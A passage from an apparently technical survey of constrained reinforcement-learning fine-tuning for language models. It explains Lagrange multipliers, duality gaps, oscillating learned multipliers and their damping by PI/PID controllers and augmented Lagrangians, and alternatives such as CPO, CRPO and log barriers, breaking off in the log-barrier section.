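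In the original example, lowering the target from 200 to 199 tokens also reduces the objective by λ, which is 0.005 per token, or 0.5 per 100 tokens. The objective is reward minus the KL penalty, so λ reflects changes in both. Between 246 and 200 tokens, the average reward falls by 0.23, from 1.46 to 1.23. A smaller KL penalty offsets about half of that loss, since the constrained policy stays closer to the reference model.

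If the bonus for length grew from 1 to 2, as it might with a different reward model, responses would average 276 tokens with no penalty. A penalty still set at λ = 0.5 would reduce the average only to 246, the same as before the constraint. The correct multiplier would now be 1, and a learned multiplier would start to rise towards it as soon as responses averaged more than 200 tokens.

### Solving for the weights in practice

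Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, used the same mathematics without a reward. They looked for the distribution closest to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, among those in which the chosen attributes had specified averages. The solution multiplies each text's original probability by an exponential factor with one weight per attribute, and each weight can be positive or negative.

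To find λ, the researchers sampled a large batch of texts from the original model and weighted each text by its exponential factor. The weighted averages estimate the average attributes under any λ, so there was no need to generate new text for each value. They then adjusted λ by gradient descent until the squared error fell below 0.01. The formula gives the relative probability of any two texts but no practical way to draw samples, so they trained a separate network to imitate the distribution.

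One experiment used a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on Wikipedia biographies. Only 7% of the biographies it generated were about women, and training with a target of 50% raised this to about 36%. Another experiment set four targets at once. The share of biographies about sports fell from 19.5% to 11.9% and the share about business from 10.9% to 10.2%, with a target of 10% for each. Art rose from about 10% to 31.6% and science from 1.5% to about 20%, with a target of 40% for each.

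The stopping rule for λ allowed an error of ten percentage points on a single target, which is loose but doesn't explain the whole shortfall in biographies of women. Khalifa and colleagues say the real difficulty is the second step, where the network has to match the distribution that the formula has fixed.

### What the theory guarantees

The multiplier gives the rate at which the best permitted value changes with the limit only if the duality gap is zero, and many problems have a gap. In the earlier cosine example, with ε = 0.5, the best permitted value is 0.866, but the dual problem's optimal value is only 0.5. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proved that constrained MDPs have no gap if the rewards and constrained quantities are bounded and at least one policy satisfies every limit with room to spare (*Slater's condition*).

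The proof works because policies can be mixed. If one policy averages 100 tokens and another averages 300, tossing a coin before each response to choose between them gives a policy that averages 200 tokens and earns the midpoint of the two rewards. The graph of P(b) therefore never dips below a straight line between two of its points, so it is concave. At each point inside its range, some straight line touches the graph from above, and the slope of that line is λ*. The cosine problem doesn't allow this mixing, because x is a single number.

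For longer sequences of decisions, Paternain and colleagues apply the same argument to occupancy measures, which record the discounted share of time a policy spends on each state-action pair. Expected rewards are linear in these shares, and any mixture of two achievable sets of shares is also achievable. The argument still holds with a KL penalty, because the divergence of a mixture is at most the average of the two divergences.

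For a limit on length, Slater's condition requires only that some policy averages fewer than b tokens. For an exact target, b should lie strictly between the lowest and highest possible averages. In the four-response example, an average of exactly 100 tokens would require P(long) = 0, which no finite λ produces. Khalifa and colleagues had the same problem when they required an attribute in every text, which makes some weights tend to infinity. The practical solution is to cap those weights.

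The duality gap can return when the environment is uncertain. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which the transition probabilities are known only to lie in a range. The example has a gap, which closes when the range shrinks to a single value. Text generation does not have this problem because appending a token has only one outcome.

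All these results allow any policy whatsoever, while a neural network can represent only some of them. Paternain and colleagues bound the resulting error. Let ε be the largest distance, in any state, between a policy's action probabilities and the nearest ones the network can produce. With a single constraint, the optimum of the network's dual problem is below P* by at most

(B₀ + λ_ε·B₁) · ε/(1 − γ),

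where B₀ and B₁ are the bounds on the reward and on the constrained quantity, and λ_ε is the multiplier for a slightly tighter limit. An expensive constraint thus magnifies the network's imperfections. So does a long horizon: at γ = 0.99 the last factor multiplies the error by 100, and with no discounting the bound becomes infinite. Treating the whole response as one action removes that factor, but ε must then cover the distribution over entire responses, which is much harder to keep small.

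Paternain and colleagues also caution that many RL policies are far from universal, because the network outputs only the mean of a distribution and perhaps its variance. This is less of a concern for language models, which assign a probability to every token. *ConstrainedSQL* (2025), which trains language models to write database queries using GRPO and learned multipliers, has a similar theorem. It shows that the gap comes mainly from the network's inability to represent every policy, and that a network that could represent every policy would have no gap.

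A small gap is useful only if training finds something close to the best policy for each λ. Paternain and colleagues tested this in a grid world where an agent had to avoid an unsafe bridge with 99% probability. When a shortest-path algorithm computed the exact best route for each λ, the gap effectively vanished. When a single policy-gradient step replaced that algorithm, the gap shrank more slowly, and the theory guarantees only that it ends up near zero. Fine-tuning a language model resembles the single-step case. The most recent analysis, *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026), proves that a modified primal-dual method reaches the exact solution when it can choose any distribution. For neural networks, it proves only that the method comes within some distance of the solution, which depends on estimation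 error and on what the network can represent.

### Why the correct λ may not be enough

Even when the gap is zero, knowing λ* may not be enough to find the policy that solves the constrained problem. In the four-response example without the KL term, the correct multiplier for a target of 200 tokens is still 0.5. A short good response then scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and a long good one scores 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, so every mixture of the two scores the same, and the average length can be anywhere from 100 to 300 tokens. At λ = 0.49 the best policy always writes long responses, and at λ = 0.51 it always writes short ones. The half-and-half mixture that solves the constrained problem is among the best policies at λ = 0.5, but the penalized reward does not steer training toward it.

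Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that, in general, every solution of the constrained problem maximizes the Lagrangian at λ*, but that other policies may maximize it too. Szepesvári explains why such ties are common. With λ frozen, the problem is an ordinary MDP, which always has a deterministic optimal policy. If only randomized policies solve the constrained problem, they must tie with a deterministic policy at λ*. He compares this with rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who plays all three moves with equal probability, every strategy breaks even on average, but only playing each move with equal probability remains safe if the opponent adapts.

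In an example from Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, an agent moves among three locations. It must spend at least a third of its time at each of two outer sites and otherwise as much time as possible at the centre. From the centre it can go to either site, and from a site it can stay or return. Choosing between the two options by a coin toss at every step solves the problem, with a third of the time spent in each place. No fixed pair of weights on time at the outer sites makes that policy the only optimal one. If both weights are below 1, the agent spends half its time at the centre, the most it can. If either is above 1, the agent stays permanently at the site with the larger weight. If both equal 1, all policies tie.

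One remedy is to make λ an input to the policy. The policy learns during training how to act at every value of λ, and λ keeps changing during use, rising for whichever site the agent has neglected. The agent keeps switching between behaviours, none of which is correct on its own, but its long-run averages meet the constraints with probability 1. The average reward falls short of the optimum by at most ηB²/2, where η is the dual step size and B bounds the violation at any step. A chatbot built this way would need to keep updating λ after release, and might write long answers for a while and then short ones. Averaging all the policies from the training run also works in theory, but this is different from averaging network weights, and storing every version of a large model is impractical.

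The KL term removes the ties. With any β above zero, π_λ is the only maximizer, so freezing λ at exactly λ* gives the constrained optimum. But a small β makes the average sensitive to errors in λ, because the average changes with λ at a rate equal to the variance of g divided by β. In the four-response example, λ = 0.5 gives the target average of 200 tokens at every β. If the developer's estimate is 0.45, the average is 205 tokens at β = 1, 246 at β = 0.1 and almost 300 at β = 0.01.

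The calculation also assumes that the network ends up at π_λ, which didn't happen in Khalifa and colleagues' experiment with biographies. The bonus weights stayed fixed while the network trained, so the bonus didn't increase when the share of women stalled at about 36%. A multiplier that responded to the measured share would have kept increasing the bonus as long as that share was below 50%.

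## Why learned multipliers oscillate, and how controllers damp them

The standard way to learn a multiplier is to adjust it after every batch in proportion to the constraint violation:

λ ← λ + η(E[g] − b).

Here η is the dual step size. With an upper limit, the program also replaces any negative λ with zero. λ equals its starting value plus η times the sum of all violations so far, so it can settle only where the violation is zero. This is how the method finds the correct multiplier λ* without being given it in advance.

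The same sum makes λ overshoot. While the attribute is above target, every batch adds to λ, even after λ has passed λ*. When the attribute gets back to the target, λ is well above λ*, and it starts to fall only once the attribute is below the target. The attribute then has to stay below target long enough to cancel the earlier excess. By then λ is too low, and the cycle starts again.

### A linear model of the overshoot

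Two equations are enough to reproduce this cycle. Let e be the violation in hundreds of tokens, and let λ be the penalty per 100 tokens. Suppose each policy update shifts the average length in proportion to the error in λ:

e′ = e − a(λ − λ*)

λ′ = λ + ηe

Primes mark values at the next step. In this example, a = 0.5, η = 0.2 and λ* = 1, and the run starts on target with λ = 0.

The first step has no penalty, so the reward lengthens responses by 50 tokens. After five steps, λ is almost correct at 0.95, but responses are already 200 tokens too long and λ keeps rising. It reaches 2.6 after about ten steps, when the average length returns to the target. At step 16, responses are 333 tokens too short, a larger error than the earlier excess.

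The swings grow at a fixed rate. Squaring both equations and adding them with weights η and a gives

ηe′² + a(λ′ − λ*)² = (1 + aη) · (ηe² + a(λ − λ*)²),

so the size of the swing grows by a factor of √(1 + aη) = √1.1 ≈ 1.049 per step. A smaller η slows the growth but never stops it.

In this version, both updates use the old values. If the program instead computes λ from the newest violation, so that λ′ = λ + ηe′, the swings stop growing but never die out. The average length cycles between 160 tokens above the target and 160 below, about every 20 steps. In *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization*, Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues (2024) prefer this alternating order, which needs no extra computation.

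Adding a term proportional to the current violation, e, to the penalty can make the swings shrink. The policy then trains against the running sum plus K_P·e, where K_P is the proportional gain. The table compares the three rules from the same starting point.

| Update rule | Highest point | Penalty weight on return to target | Lowest point | Change in swing per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | +203 tokens | 2.6 | −333 tokens | × 1.049 |
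| Alternating | +160 tokens | 2.0 | −160 tokens | × 1 |
| Simultaneous, with K_P = 0.6 | +110 tokens | 1.3 | −36 tokens | × 0.894 |

The proportional term damps oscillation because it falls as soon as the violation falls. Suppose the excess drops from 100 tokens to 60. The running sum still adds 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 to the penalty, but the proportional part drops by 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The penalty therefore falls while responses are still too long, so they shorten more slowly before they reach the target.

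With simultaneous updates, each step multiplies the size of the swing by √(1 − a(K_P − η)), so the swing shrinks only if K_P is larger than η. Alternating updates already include the newest violation in the sum, which has the same effect as a proportional gain of η. Any small positive K_P therefore damps the cycle under alternating updates, and K_P = 0.6 multiplies the swing by 0.837 per step.

Raising the proportional gain K_P speeds convergence only up to a point. In the simultaneous version, the oscillation disappears at K_P ≈ 1.26, where the error is multiplied by about 0.68 each step. At K_P = 3 there is still no lasting oscillation, but the slowest-decaying part of the error is multiplied by 0.93 each step, because the large proportional term keeps the violation small and the running sum therefore takes longer to reach λ*. Above K_P = 4.1, the length jumps from one side of the target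 to the other with growing errors.

Noise is another reason to limit K_P. If response lengths have a standard deviation of 200 tokens, the average of 100 independent responses has a standard error of 20 tokens. With K_P = 0.6, an error of that size moves the penalty by about 0.12, or 12% of λ*. Smoothing the measured violation reduces the noise but delays the signal. In the linear model, a moving average over about two steps keeps most of the damping, with a factor of 0.917. An average over about 20 steps, roughly one full cycle, gives a factor of 1.045, which is almost as bad as using no proportional term.

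### Platt and Barr's oscillator

John Platt and Alan Barr analysed the general case in 1988, in *Constrained Differential Optimization*. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, build on their derivation. Let x be the parameters of a network, f(x) the loss, which here is the negative of the KL-penalized reward, and h(x) = E[g] − b the violation. With very small steps, training follows

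ẋ = −∇f − λ∇h and λ̇ = ηh,

where a dot means the rate of change over training time. Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives

ẍ + Aẋ + ηh∇h = 0, with A = ∇²f + λ∇²h.

This is the equation of a damped oscillator, such as a weight on a spring. The last term acts as the spring, which pulls the parameters toward h = 0 and gets stiffer as η grows. The middle term acts as friction. Platt and Barr proved that the system settles on a solution that meets the constraint if A is positive definite, which means there is friction in every direction.

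The linear model has no damping. Real fine-tuning may have some, because a KL penalty gives training a single optimal policy to converge to for each fixed λ. Suppose that when λ is correct, each policy update removes a fraction d of the violation. Simultaneous updates then converge if d is larger than aη, which is 10% in the example. A smaller KL coefficient β provides less damping, so the run is more likely to oscillate.

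Adding the proportional term replaces A with A + K_P∇h∇hᵀ. The added matrix is positive semidefinite and acts only along directions in which the attribute changes, so it damps the oscillation without affecting training in other directions.

### PID control in Safety Gym

Stooke and colleagues recognized the running sum as the "I" in PID control, a feedback rule that engineers use to hold temperatures and speeds at a set value. They added the other two parts:

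λ = max(0, K_P·e + K_I·I + K_D·D).

Here e is the current violation, I is the sum of violations, kept at or above zero, and D is the recent increase in the constrained quantity, or zero if it fell. Setting K_P and K_D to zero recovers the standard update, with K_I as the dual step size. For an exact target, I and λ must both be allowed to go negative, and D must include decreases as well as increases.

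The integral term is still necessary. Without it, a steady penalty requires a steady violation, since K_P·e must equal λ*. In the linear model with K_P = 0.6, responses would settle 167 tokens above the target. *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) replaces the sum with a moving average of violations, which prevents the sum's rapid growth when training starts from an unsafe policy under a tight limit. But at rest the average equals the current violation, so a nonzero λ again requires a nonzero violation. With gains of 0.6 and 0.2, the average length would settle 125 tokens above the target. A cap on λ limits the effect of the sum's growth without causing a steady violation, as long as the cap is above λ*. The PID class in OmniSafe's *Lagrange Multiplier* documentation has settings for this cap and for smoothing the proportional and derivative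 terms.

The experiments used Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks. The robots range from a point that moves in a plane to Doggo, a four-legged robot with 12 joints. A robot earns reward for moving to a goal, and a new goal appears whenever it arrives. Hazards lie at random positions, often on the way to the goal, and touching them adds to a cost. The constraint limits the average total cost of a 1,000-step episode. Stooke and colleagues trained the robots with PPO, using a separate value function for the cost and a rescaled objective.

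With the standard update, cost oscillated or overshot and was slow to settle in most environments. The cost and the multiplier were a quarter of a cycle apart, as in the linear model, where λ peaks when the length crosses its target. In one of the harder Doggo tasks, adding a proportional term (K_P = 1) to the integral term (K_I = 0.01) removed the oscillation at all four cost limits, from 50 to 200, and reward stayed good.

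In another Doggo task, the researchers varied K_I over several orders of magnitude. Raising it made the oscillations both shorter and smaller until they disappeared. The linear model with alternating updates predicts this pattern. In that model, cycle length and peak height are both roughly proportional to 1/√η, so quadrupling the step size roughly halves both. However, the robots' returns (their total reward) fell when K_I was high, which is a reason not to simply use a large value.

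Stooke and colleagues traced the loss to the multiplier. At K_I = 0.1 with no proportional term, the cost responded quickly, but λ jumped between extremes from one update to the next, so some updates trained the policy almost entirely on reward and others almost entirely on cost. With K_I = 0.001 and a proportional term, λ stayed fairly steady despite the noise, and the policy could learn from the reward at every update. A graph of average length therefore isn't enough to judge a controller when fine-tuning a language model, because the length may stay on target while large swings in λ slow learning.

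Proportional control also made K_I easier to choose. With K_P at 0.25 or 1, most oscillations shrank to the level of the noise for any K_I above 0.0001, and returns stayed relatively high up to a K_I of about 0.1. The total violation over a training run was lower with proportional control in all four environments tested, as long as K_I was below 0.1. Results for each setting were averaged over four runs.

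The derivative term reacts to a rising cost before the cost reaches its limit. It removed the overshoot that remained under the standard update and under proportional-integral (PI) control. In a run with the point robot where the cost limit rose from 10 to 35 partway through, the derivative term made the cost climb more gradually to its new level. A gradual climb helps when someone needs time to notice a developing danger, but this is seldom necessary when the controlled attribute is the use of bullet points.

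None of these gains carries over directly to another problem. Multiplying the reward by 10 multiplies λ* by 10, so every gain must also grow tenfold to keep the dynamics unchanged. Stooke and colleagues tuned their gains by hand and proposed rescaling the gradients so that one setting would work across reward scales.

### Why momentum does not help

Momentum, the usual way to smooth an optimizer, adds a fraction β of the previous step to the new gradient. In ordinary minimization, this keeps the parameters moving through noise and along shallow slopes. A multiplier needs the opposite effect because it already keeps moving in the same direction for too long.

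Sohrabi and colleagues made this precise with νPI, a PI controller that smooths the violation in its proportional term. Its update is

λₜ₊₁ = λ₀ + κ_p·ξₜ + κ_i·(e₀ + … + eₜ), with ξₜ = ν·ξₜ₋₁ + (1 − ν)·eₜ.

Setting ν to zero gives ordinary PI control. The paper proves that standard momentum with step size α is a special case of this rule, with ν = β and

κ_i = α/(1 − β), κ_p = −αβ/(1 − β)².

Momentum with α = 0.2 and β = 0.5 is the same as a controller with κ_i = 0.4 and κ_p = −0.4. The negative κ_p destabilizes the system by acting like negative friction, making λ rise faster when the violation is shrinking and more slowly when it is growing. In the linear model with alternating updates, oscillations that would otherwise stay the same size grow by a factor of 1.067 per step. Nesterov momentum, a common variant, can't produce a positive κ_p for any β. Standard momentum with a negative β can,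 but the damping is weak. At β = −0.5, each step multiplies the size of the oscillation by 0.989.

The paper's simplest test trained a linear classifier to separate two kinds of iris flower, with one constraint and one multiplier for each training example. Even though every method was tuned to get as close as possible to the correct multipliers, only νPI converged to them, and it needed a κ_p of at least 1. Plain ascent, Adam (a standard optimizer with adaptive step sizes), and positive or negative momentum did not. Every method that didn't diverge still classified the flowers perfectly, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed that most methods had the wrong multipliers.

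The harm from overshooting was clearer in an image classifier where each layer could keep at most 30% of its weights active. With plain ascent, the layers ended 5 to 28 percentage points below that limit, and test accuracy was 84.1%. Momentum at β = 0.3 left them 2 to 26 points below, with 82.5% accuracy. With νPI, every layer finished between 1.7 points below the limit and 0.1 above it, and accuracy was 86.2%. The same κ_p worked for all layers. In a related test with a single limit for the whole network, setting κ_p too high left the model above its limit at the end of training.

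They also tested a shortcut that resets λ to zero as soon as the constraint holds. It avoided most of the overshoot in the image classifier and reached 85.3% accuracy, but it depends on knowing exactly when the constraint holds. A noisy batch average can dip below a limit by chance, and the reset would then remove a penalty that is still needed. The reset also makes no sense for an exact target, where the correct penalty is usually not zero.

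Noise caused trouble for νPI as well. In a classification task with ten fairness constraints, the multipliers were unstable without smoothing, even though the researchers measured the constraints on the whole training set once per pass. Heavy smoothing, with ν = 0.99, stabilized them and led to faster convergence than plain ascent. All methods finished with a maximum violation of about 1.7%, so the controller improved the course of training more than the final violation. Sohrabi and colleagues suggest tuning νPI by starting with a large κ_p and then searching for κ_i near a step size that works for plain ascent.

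### PI control as an augmented Lagrangian

The augmented Lagrangian method is an older remedy for oscillation, from 1969. It adds a quadratic penalty on the violation:

L_c = E[r] − λh − (c/2)h².

The quadratic term alone would leave the average off target, as with a fixed squared penalty. Together with a learned λ it does not, because λ supplies the steady pressure and the quadratic term vanishes at the target. The gradient of L_c with respect to the parameters is

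∇E[r] − (λ + c·h)∇h.

The policy therefore trains with a penalty weight of λ plus c times the current violation, which has the same form as PI control with K_P = c. *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) Is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise* (Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) proves that, for equality constraints, PI control and the augmented Lagrangian method produce exactly the same sequence of model parameters if c equals the proportional gain and the starting multipliers are matched. This holds for any first-order optimizer, including Adam. "Optimistic ascent" is a third name for the rule, which adds K_P times the latest change in the violation to each multiplier update.

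The theorem explains why the earlier cosine example needed a PI controller. With the limit sin x ≤ 0.5 and the correct multiplier, the Lagrangian's second derivative at the solution is −1.155, so the solution is a maximum of the Lagrangian. The quadratic term adds 0.75c to that derivative, which makes the solution a minimum once c exceeds 1.54. A PI controller with a large enough proportional gain has the same effect without the quadratic term. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien prove that with a large enough gain and small enough steps, PI control converges locally to every solution that meets standard regularity conditions and to no other points, while plain updates can miss some of those solutions.

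With upper limits, the two methods match less closely. They follow different paths because they clip negative multipliers at different points in the calculation, but they have the same stable solutions. Global convergence follows only for a convex loss with linear equality constraints.

According to the proof, oscillations near a solution disappear completely when the gain is above some threshold. But as the gain grows without bound, the problem becomes ill-conditioned, meaning that some directions converge much more slowly than others. The threshold depends on the solution itself, so the developer can't compute it beforehand. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien suggest borrowing schedules from the augmented Lagrangian literature, which raise c when the violation isn't shrinking fast enough.

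The theorem also requires a single gradient step between multiplier updates, which is a more serious limit for RL fine-tuning. When there are several steps, only the first matches the augmented Lagrangian, and the rest minimize the ordinary Lagrangian with a fixed multiplier. PPO usually takes several steps on each batch, and Stooke and colleagues made eight passes over each batch for every update of λ. The theorem therefore doesn't strictly cover the experiments that made PI control popular. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien recommend the explicit augmented Lagrangian in such cases, because its quadratic term recalculates the penalty at every step. Their analysis also assumes that the measured violation has no noise.

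### Slow multipliers and the last policy

Many convergence proofs avoid oscillation by assuming that the multiplier moves much more slowly than the policy. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) takes this approach. If λ hardly changes while the policy trains, the policy stays close to the best response to the current λ, and small enough multiplier steps descend the convex dual function to λ*.

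When the pull d is added to the linear model, a slow enough multiplier stops the oscillation entirely. With simultaneous updates and d = 0.2, this happens once η is at or below 0.02. But if η is lowered to 0.002, the average length runs up to about 250 tokens above the target early on, and the excess then takes about 135 steps to halve. The audio-reasoning runs described earlier lasted only 400 steps. Stooke and colleagues similarly object that the proofs allow many policies to break the constraint before the penalty takes full effect. If d is zero, as in the original model, slowing the multiplier only makes the cycles longer and higher.

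Other guarantees concern the average over training rather than the final policy. For the standard update without clipping, a short calculation gives

average violation over T steps = (λ_T − λ₀)/(ηT).

If λ rises from 0 to 1 over 500 steps with η = 0.2, the average violation is 0.01, or one token, however much the length swung in between. In the linear model's endless cycle, violations cancel over each period, but a developer who stops at a random moment may get a policy that is 160 tokens off target. The guarantee covers only the mixture of all the run's policies, which is impractical to use.

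*Last-iterate convergence* is the stronger property that the current policy itself approaches the solution. The proportional term gives the linear model this property. For language models, the optimistic method of Li, Ju and Shroff has it in theory if the policy can be any distribution. *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026) aims for it with a quadratic term. Its robot experiments measure the final policy of each of five runs over ten episodes, which is the right test for this property. However, the settings came from a grid search that picked the highest return among settings within a slightly relaxed limit, so the results don't measure how often an untuned run would end on target.

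A developer could also save checkpoints and pick one that happens to be on target. There would be many in the cycling model, where the length crosses its target about every ten steps. But the penalty is furthest from its correct value at those crossings, and the policy has just trained for a long stretch at the wrong weight.

### Independent tests of the remedies

The broadest comparison is less favourable to PI control than the original experiments were. In *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) trained robots with PPO on four navigation tasks and four speed tasks, with two cost limits for each task. They compared the standard update, PI control and a fixed multiplier chosen for each limit after training with 25 different values. Every result is an average over ten runs. The table summarizes the 16 combinations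 of task and limit.

| Method | Average cost over the limit | Mean distance from the limit | Highest return within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard update | 4 of 16 | 10% | 7 of 16 |
| PI control | 7 of 16 | 28% | 6 of 16 |
| Fixed multiplier | 7 of 16 | 41% | 2 of 16 |

In the remaining combination, all three methods exceeded the limit. The distances count results below the limit as well as above it, although staying below an upper limit is not a failure. They are still the most useful figures in the study for a developer who wants a particular level. The standard update came closest to the limit despite its oscillations, and the fixed multiplier was furthest from it even after an extensive search.

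Spoor and colleagues found that PI control could damp the oscillations, but they conclude that it shifts the stability problem to the choice of gains, because the method needs careful tuning to do better consistently. They tested only one setting, with K_P and K_I both at 0.0001 and no derivative term. The standard update used a step size of 0.035, so the two methods differed in how quickly they accumulated violations as well as in the proportional term. The low K_I may explain some of the missed limits, such as an average cost of 27 against a limit of 10. The study is good evidence that PI control can fail with plausible settings, but it provides little evidence of how well the method can work when tuned.

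Results also varied a lot between runs. On one navigation task where the cost limit was 25, the standard update had an average cost of 19.9, with a standard deviation of 7.7 across runs. A method can meet its limit on average while some runs exceed it, and Spoor and colleagues ask whether developers should train with a stricter limit than the one they need.

*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that PID control still oscillates because it is sensitive to its settings and reacts late. The paper instead uses active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), which estimates the combined effect of everything the controller doesn't model and compensates for it. It reports reductions of up to 74% in safety violations and 67% in average costs. The method includes PID control as a special case, so some of the advantage may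 come from having more settings to adjust.

Oscillation is worse with many multipliers than with one. In safe RL, a constraint may have to hold in every state, which requires a separate multiplier for each. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies neural networks that take a state as input and return its multiplier. Such a network generalizes, so raising the penalty in a dangerous state also raises it in safe states nearby. As the policy changes, the network is trained on different states and may stop assigning penalties that are still necessary. The same problems could arise in language-model training if λ depended on the prompt.

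Their remedy combines a quadratic penalty with a different way of training the multiplier network. They calculate the value each multiplier should have after the update, max(0, λ + ρ·violation), and train the network to predict it, instead of pushing the network's parameters in the direction of the violation. The coefficient ρ starts small and rises by 1% at a time while violations remain large, up to 5. They update the multiplier network only once every 200 policy steps.

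On eight robot tasks with five runs each, the method had the best overall balance of return and cost. Both the single multiplier and an earlier multiplier network oscillated strongly. PID control and a simpler augmented Lagrangian reduced the oscillations but often lowered return too. When the researchers kept the quadratic penalty but returned to ordinary gradient updates for the network, the oscillations increased, so the penalty alone was not enough to damp them. They also prove that the multipliers converge, but the proof relies on conditions that policies trained by deep RL rarely meet. It assumes that the reward is concave and the constraint convex in the policy, and that the network can represent the multipliers exactly.

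## Constraint methods that do not keep adjusting a multiplier

A learned multiplier overshoots because it accumulates violations across batches. Several methods from safe RL avoid this by using only the current measurement to decide how strongly to enforce the constraint. With a KL penalty, a developer can also calculate the multiplier before training and keep it fixed.

### Solving a small constrained problem at every update

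Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, introduced an algorithm known as CPO. Each update raises the reward as far as possible while keeping the attribute's predicted average within the limit. It also keeps the policy inside a *trust region*, a small KL distance from the policy before the update. (The usual KL penalty measures distance from the reference model instead.)

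Let Δ be the change in the network's parameters, u and v the slopes of the average reward and the average attribute, e the current violation, and H the curvature of the KL divergence. CPO solves

maximize u·Δ subject to e + v·Δ ≤ 0 and ½ΔᵀHΔ ≤ δ,

where δ sets the size of the trust region. When both limits bind, the solution is

Δ = H⁻¹(u − νv)/α.

Here ν is a Lagrange multiplier for this one update, and α scales the step to fit the trust region. CPO computes both from the latest batch and then discards them.

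Suppose one parameter changes only length, by 100 tokens per unit, and another changes only quality. Raising either by one unit adds 1 to the reward, and the trust region allows a move of up to 0.5 in any direction.

| Average before the update | Change in length | Gain in quality | ν |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 tokens below the limit | +35 tokens | 0.35 | 0 |
| 20 tokens below | +20 tokens | 0.46 | 0.56 |
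| At the limit | 0 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 30 tokens above | −30 tokens | 0.40 | 1.75 |
| 60 tokens above | −50 tokens | 0 | none |

When the average exceeds the limit by 30 tokens, one update brings it back to the limit, and ν immediately drops from 1.75 to 1. A learned multiplier would still include the earlier excess. In the last row, no step within the trust region can reach the limit, so CPO takes a recovery step that only shortens responses, without using the reward.

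When responses reach the length limit, gradient projection removes the part of the update that would lengthen them. Achiam and colleagues cite a 2007 algorithm by Uchibe and Doya that used this kind of projection, but note that it could not stop a policy from violating a constraint in the first place.

The predictions are reliable only near the current policy. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), which builds on CPO, describes them as first-order approximations, which match the true averages in value and slope at the current policy. Measurement noise also affects the policy, because CPO is designed to cancel the whole measured violation at once. If the batch average has a standard error of 20 tokens, the policy's true average will also fluctuate by about 20 tokens.

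Achiam and colleagues prove that an exact solution of the trust-region problem exceeds the limit by at most

√(2δ)·γ·ε/(1 − γ)²,

where γ is the discount factor and ε is the largest average cost advantage of the new policy in any state. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, this comes to 1,400ε, so the guarantee is loose for long tasks. If a whole response counts as one action, γ is effectively zero and the term vanishes. The errors from sampling and from linearizing the problem remain.

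The main obstacle to using CPO on language models is the computation each step requires. H has one row and one column per parameter, so inverting it is infeasible for a large network. CPO instead approximates H⁻¹u and H⁻¹v with the conjugate gradient method, which takes repeated passes through the network. It then solves for ν and shrinks the step until the estimated constraints hold. PPO needs only ordinary gradients. Achiam and colleagues trained small policies, with two hidden layers of 64 and 32 units.

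*Constrained Policy Optimization* compares CPO with a learned multiplier on simulated robots. CPO held the cost almost exactly at the limit in the two simplest tasks, while the learned multiplier often over- or undercorrected. In another task, a four-legged robot earned reward for running in a circle but had to stay inside a narrower safe area. The learned multiplier kept the cost roughly within the limit until about iteration 350, when the robot learned to run. The correct multiplier then rose faster than the learned one could follow, and the cost spiked. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 prevented violations in the simplest tasks but could substantially reduce reward. The comparison used the standard update with a constant step size, so it doesn't show how CPO compares with a damped controller.

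The published version of CPO enforces only an upper limit. An exact target would require e + v·Δ = 0 and a ν that can be negative, a small mathematical change that Achiam and colleagues did not test. CPO needs a choice of δ but no initial multiplier or dual step size. In most of their tasks, the researchers also constrained a stricter quantity than the true cost, which made up for nearly all of the approximation error. The resulting margin is sensible for a safety limit, but it would add error when the goal is an exact target.

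### Switching between the reward and the constraint

*CRPO* (2020) uses no multiplier, so the developer has no dual step size or cap on λ to tune. If the measured average is within the limit, the method updates the policy one step to increase reward. Otherwise, it updates the policy one step only to reduce the attribute. Both steps can use any policy optimizer, including PPO.

Suppose a reward step adds 50 tokens to the average length and a constraint step removes 150. If the length starts at the limit, it goes to 50 tokens above, then 100 below, 50 below, and back to the limit. This cycle repeats, with a mean length 25 tokens below the limit. The swings can't grow, because the rule uses only the latest measurement, but they shrink only if the steps get smaller.

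One step in four is a constraint step here. Each step updates the policy for either the reward or the constraint, so the two are combined only over a full cycle. Similar swings lowered robots' returns in Stooke and colleagues' experiments, so CRPO's simplicity may come with lower reward.

Switching can't hold an exact target, because the measured average would almost never equal it, so the policy would hardly ever train on the reward. Switching could instead keep average response length within a band. The policy would train to shorten its responses when the average is above the ceiling, to lengthen them when it is below the floor, and to increase reward when it is in between. The band would have to be wider than the noise in the batch average, or that noise would determine which objective the policy trains on at many steps.

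### Log barriers

A log barrier penalizes the policy more and more steeply as it approaches the limit from inside. Liu, Ding and Liu (2019), in *IPO*, add one to PPO's objective. In terms of average reward, training maximizes

E[r] + log(b − E[g])/t,

where t sets how closely the barrier follows the limit. Differentiating the barrier gives the weight it puts on the attribute:

λ = 1/(t(b − E[g])).

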